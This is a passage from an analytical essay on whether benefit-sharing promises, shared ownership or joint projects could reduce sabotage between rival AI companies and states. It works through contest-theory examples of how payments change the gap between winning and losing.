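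Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, and 5 per cent of that would be about $50 billion. Yet giving away 5 per cent of the revenue in the example would cut Anthropic's own spread only from 100 to 97. It would not change a rival's spread, because the rival would receive nothing if Anthropic won.

OpenAI had earlier made a stronger formal commitment, capping investors' returns and promising anything above the cap to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues note that, according to press reports by early 2025, the company planned to abandon this arrangement to attract investors. A promise to share future profits becomes more expensive as those profits become more likely, which gives the company more reason to abandon it.

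Governments have mostly supported third countries rather than their rivals. The United States pledged $100 million to expand access to AI in developing countries, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative includes shared benefits among its principles. Even so, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic mechanisms for sharing. No agreement for rival developers or rival states to pay each other appears to have been in force by December 2026.

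The moral case for sharing also supports paying other recipients. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but they leave open which institutions should deliver that benefit. One person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day. These people have some of the strongest claims to help but almost no ability to disrupt an AI developer. A programme designed to relieve poverty would therefore pay different people from one designed to prevent sabotage, and neither would substitute well for the other.

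### Which motives a payment can answer

Rivals may compete for profit, military advantage, political control or their own survival. Of these, a payment can directly replace only lost profit. The next table shows how a prize of 100 changes if both rivals promise to give away 30 per cent of the revenue, depending on how much of the prize is revenue.

| Prize | Spread if they pay the loser | Spread if they pay outsiders |
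|---|---|---|
| 90 revenue, 10 control or security | 46 | 73 |
| 60 revenue, 40 control or security | 64 | 82 |
| 20 revenue, 80 control or security | 88 | 94 |

The first row could describe two companies under the same government, which protects both from violence and enforces their contracts. The last row is closer to two hostile states. The same percentage cuts the spread by more than half in the first row but by only an eighth in the last.

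*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two reasons why a state might disrupt a rival's work on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use the AI to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the AI, which would endanger every country, including the rival itself.

Money can partly reduce the fear of domination. A state that expects to be poorer but safe after losing will value a share of the revenue, but one that expects to be conquered won't, because the conqueror could take the money back. If Ben's side counts the promised 18 as worthless for this reason, its spread is 82, the same as if the money had gone to outsiders. Security guarantees or a real share of control would help more, if Ben's side believed in them.

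Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about citizens whose jobs disappear. Distributed wealth "can prove fleeting" if governments later withhold it, so they would also give each person control over a portion of computing power. The argument is stronger between states, because a defeated state can't sue the winner or vote it out, as citizens sometimes can with their government.

Payment does almost nothing to reduce a state's fear that a rival will lose control of its AI project, because revenue is no use to a state that the project has destroyed. A state that disrupts the project out of this fear is taking a precaution rather than trying to win, so the disruption doesn't fit the definition of sabotage used for contests. Tan's "saviour premium", which persists even when the prize is shared equally, comes from the same fear. Inspections, stronger safeguards and slower development address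 the fear directly. Sharing the prize can help indirectly if it makes the rival less inclined to take risks with safety.

How much states care about each motive is uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, people who thought that way would have an enmity of 1 or more. However, the slogan is a historical analogy and doesn't measure what officials now believe.

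Hendrycks and colleagues might not want to weaken the motive for disruption yet, because they argue that the threat of disruption deters any state from trying to dominate the others, much as nuclear weapons deter attack. Their plan includes negotiated benefit-sharing later, during a period of growth and better relations. Payments that made states less willing to interfere could remove a restraint on reckless projects. But a smaller prize spread also makes dominance less attractive, and deterrence can fail if one side misjudges what the other is building. The case for waiting is strongest if payments would make the deterring state less willing to interfere without reducing its rival's ambition to dominate.

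### Agreeing on a prize that nobody sets

The employer in Lazear's model can narrow the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes on its own. A government can do something similar by taxing companies at home, but no government can tax both American and Chinese developers. Rivals would have to agree to a smaller gap, and the leader has the least reason to agree.

If Ana and Ben have even chances of winning, an agreement that the winner pays the loser 18 costs neither of them anything on average. If Ana has an 80 per cent chance, she expects to pay 14.4 and receive 3.6, a net loss of 10.8. She would sign only if the reduction in sabotage saved her at least that much.

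Unequal promises could solve this problem. Suppose Ana promises to pay 7.2 if she wins, and Ben promises to pay 28.8 if he does. Each then expects to pay 5.76 and receive 5.76, so neither loses anything on average. The spread is still 64 for both, since Ana has 92.8 if she wins and 28.8 if she loses, while Ben has 71.2 and 7.2.

These terms require Ana and Ben to agree on the odds. If each thinks they have a 60 per cent chance of winning, each expects to lose 3.6 from an equal exchange of promises, and neither will accept worse terms than the other. An early agreement is easier to reach because nobody has a clear lead yet. O'Keefe and colleagues call the windfall clause time-sensitive for the same reason. The 2019 version puts the expected cost, in present value, at about $649 million for a company with a 1 per cent chance of the $5 trillion profit and about $6.5 billion for one with a 10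 per cent chance.

Investors may also prefer developers that don't sign, because those companies can keep all their profits. That would put signatories at a disadvantage, so O'Keefe and colleagues want obligations that leave signatories able to compete. Low rates would do that, but would barely narrow the prize spread.

Competition law may be another obstacle. The 2020 report notes that American regulators have accepted that companies can cooperate on social responsibility without harming competition. An agreement to pay one another would be harder to defend, because it would reduce each company's reward for beating the others, and customers benefit from some of that rivalry. In the extreme case, Lazear and Rosen's workers would stop working if they pooled their prizes. Regulators who also worried about dangerous racing might accept some loss of effort, but they would need to decide how much.

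### Keeping the promise after winning

A promise can reduce sabotage only if the rivals expect the winner to keep it. If Ana and Ben both see only a one-in-four chance that the winner will pay the 18, the expected payment is 4.5, and the spread falls to 91 instead of 64.

States often fail to pay even when they can easily afford to. Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid. A state with overwhelmingly powerful AI would have even less to fear from breaking its word. Justen warns that it might escape nearly any commitment with little penalty, and that others who foresee this may refuse deals they would otherwise want.

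Justen suggests building trust through small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could resume work if the United States broke the agreement. If one side cheats, the other loses only what it gave up in the latest step. The two could also place valuable resources with a neutral third party, which would withhold them from whoever cheated.

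Like the regular payments in Stafford and Trager's model, these methods work best while the laggard can still catch up. A neutral third party can't hold revenue that doesn't exist yet, so the deposit has to come from present wealth, which may be tiny compared with the eventual prize. If a state deposits 5 and later owes 18, it gains 13 by defaulting and forfeiting the deposit.

Shared ownership works better for companies. If Ana's and Ben's firms each hold 30 per cent of the other from the start, in non-voting shares with a claim on revenue, the loser already has its share when the contest ends. The spread is then 64 without any further promise. The winner could still try to hide profits, but courts have long experience of protecting shareholders.

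States could use a public fund in a similar way. Dennis and colleagues describe a multilateral "AI Growth Bond", under which a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. If the fund owned both American and Chinese companies, each country would have a stake in the other's success. But if it paid both governments the same amount whoever won, the dividends would not change the gap between winning and losing, as with the worldwide fund. The gap would shrink only by what the winner gives up, and shrinking it further would require paying more to the side that lost. Either government could also seize the fund's shares in its own companies during a crisis, so the fund would offer weaker protection between states than between firms under one legal system.

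### Payments that strengthen a rival

The loser of one contest may use the payment it receives to prepare for the next. Money makes this easy, because the recipient can spend it on anything. Suppose the 18 that Ana pays Ben raises his chance of winning a second contest against her by 10 percentage points. If the spread is 64 again, the payment costs her another 6.4 in expected winnings.

She could restrict what Ben does with the money, for example by paying for hospitals or sending it directly to citizens. But the aid would then be worth less to him, and he might still move his own funds from hospitals to AI. If he values restricted aid at half its cost, he gains only 9 from it and the spread is 73 instead of 64. Inspecting his AI programme might be a better safeguard, since it wouldn't reduce the value of what he received.

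A consolation prize that discourages sabotage among existing rivals can also attract new ones. Justen points out that if states expected the United States to pay them to slow down their AI programmes, they might speed them up to gain bargaining power. Fixing the list of recipients early would reduce this incentive, although a newcomer with a dangerous enough programme could demand to reopen the deal.

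Sharing access to AI poses a different danger because it can strengthen the motive for sabotage. If Ben can use Ana's best models to improve his own, their chances of winning become more equal, but their prizes do not. Handicaps in horse racing also make the chances more equal, and they seem to strengthen the motive for sabotage in the same way. Dennis and colleagues also warn that shared technology could draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

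Justen's suggestions for avoiding this include sharing models that are one to three generations old, models built for a single purpose such as health care, or access that the provider can monitor and withdraw. Medical AI could make losing less harmful without helping the loser build a stronger general model. Revocable access is riskier because a country may come to depend on it for public services, and the provider could then threaten to withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues list such coercion among the main risks of benefit-sharing. If Ben's side receives access worth 18 but fears losing 10 in political control through dependence, its net gain is only 8.

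A joint project would avoid the choice between sharing money and sharing capability. Members would build and own the AI together, so none would gain by damaging another's separate programme. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a multinational consortium among several earlier proposals for combining safety with benefit-sharing. Hendrycks and colleagues say policymakers have shown less interest in an international consortium than in a national project.

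Their reluctance is understandable, since members of a joint project would share the 40 as well as the 60. They would have to decide who controls the AI, and each might worry that another would leave with what it had learned. They might also compete for influence inside the project and obstruct each other. A consortium that excluded a major rival would still be competing with it. Joint ownership therefore goes further than payments in theory, but it requires states to share the part of the prize they least want to give up.

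### Whether the winner takes everything

How much benefit-sharing is needed depends on what the loser would have without an agreement. The argument that the race is winner-take-all starts with the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold acceleration, which would fit a decade of progress into a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace. They think the leader's advantage could last for years or indefinitely, and could bring military dominance as well as profit.

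O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that large AI companies may have a commercial advantage, because of economies of scale and because they can use data gathered in one business to improve another. But they note that economists disagree about how concentrated the industry will become, and that if AI transfers poorly between tasks, there might be many specialised monopolies instead of one general one.

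So far, AI has spread quickly. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. Dennis and colleagues observed that most of the world could use free models close to the best available. In December 2026, the best open models were Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. A developer that close behind still has plenty to sell. But the leading laboratories have stronger models they haven't released, so the gap between public models may understate their lead.

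Stock market valuations do not show clearly whether investors expect one AI company to take everything. In October 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for very large public offerings, which suggests that investors did not expect a single winner. But high valuations for several rivals are also compatible with a winner-take-all race whose winner nobody can yet identify, because an investor might pay $1 trillion for a company that has a 10 per cent chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worthless.

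States seem to regard leadership in AI as important for security as well as trade. American and Chinese leaders have both called it a national priority, and a caption in Pollard and Grantham-Philips says the United Nations Security Council held a meeting on AI in September 2026. Neither fact shows that governments think second place is worthless. Their willingness to help third countries doesn't show that they see value in second place either, since Dennis and colleagues describe such help partly as a way to win allies and markets from a competitor.

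If the loser keeps part of the market, sharing has a smaller gap to close and is easier to enforce. Suppose the winner earns 40 of the revenue and the loser 20, while the winner still gets the 40 in control or security. The spread is 60 without sharing, and a promise to give the loser 30 per cent of the winner's revenue lowers it to 36. The loser also remains strong enough to retaliate if the winner doesn't pay. If the winner takes all 60 of the revenue, the same promise lowers the spread from 100 to 64, and the loser may have no way to collect.
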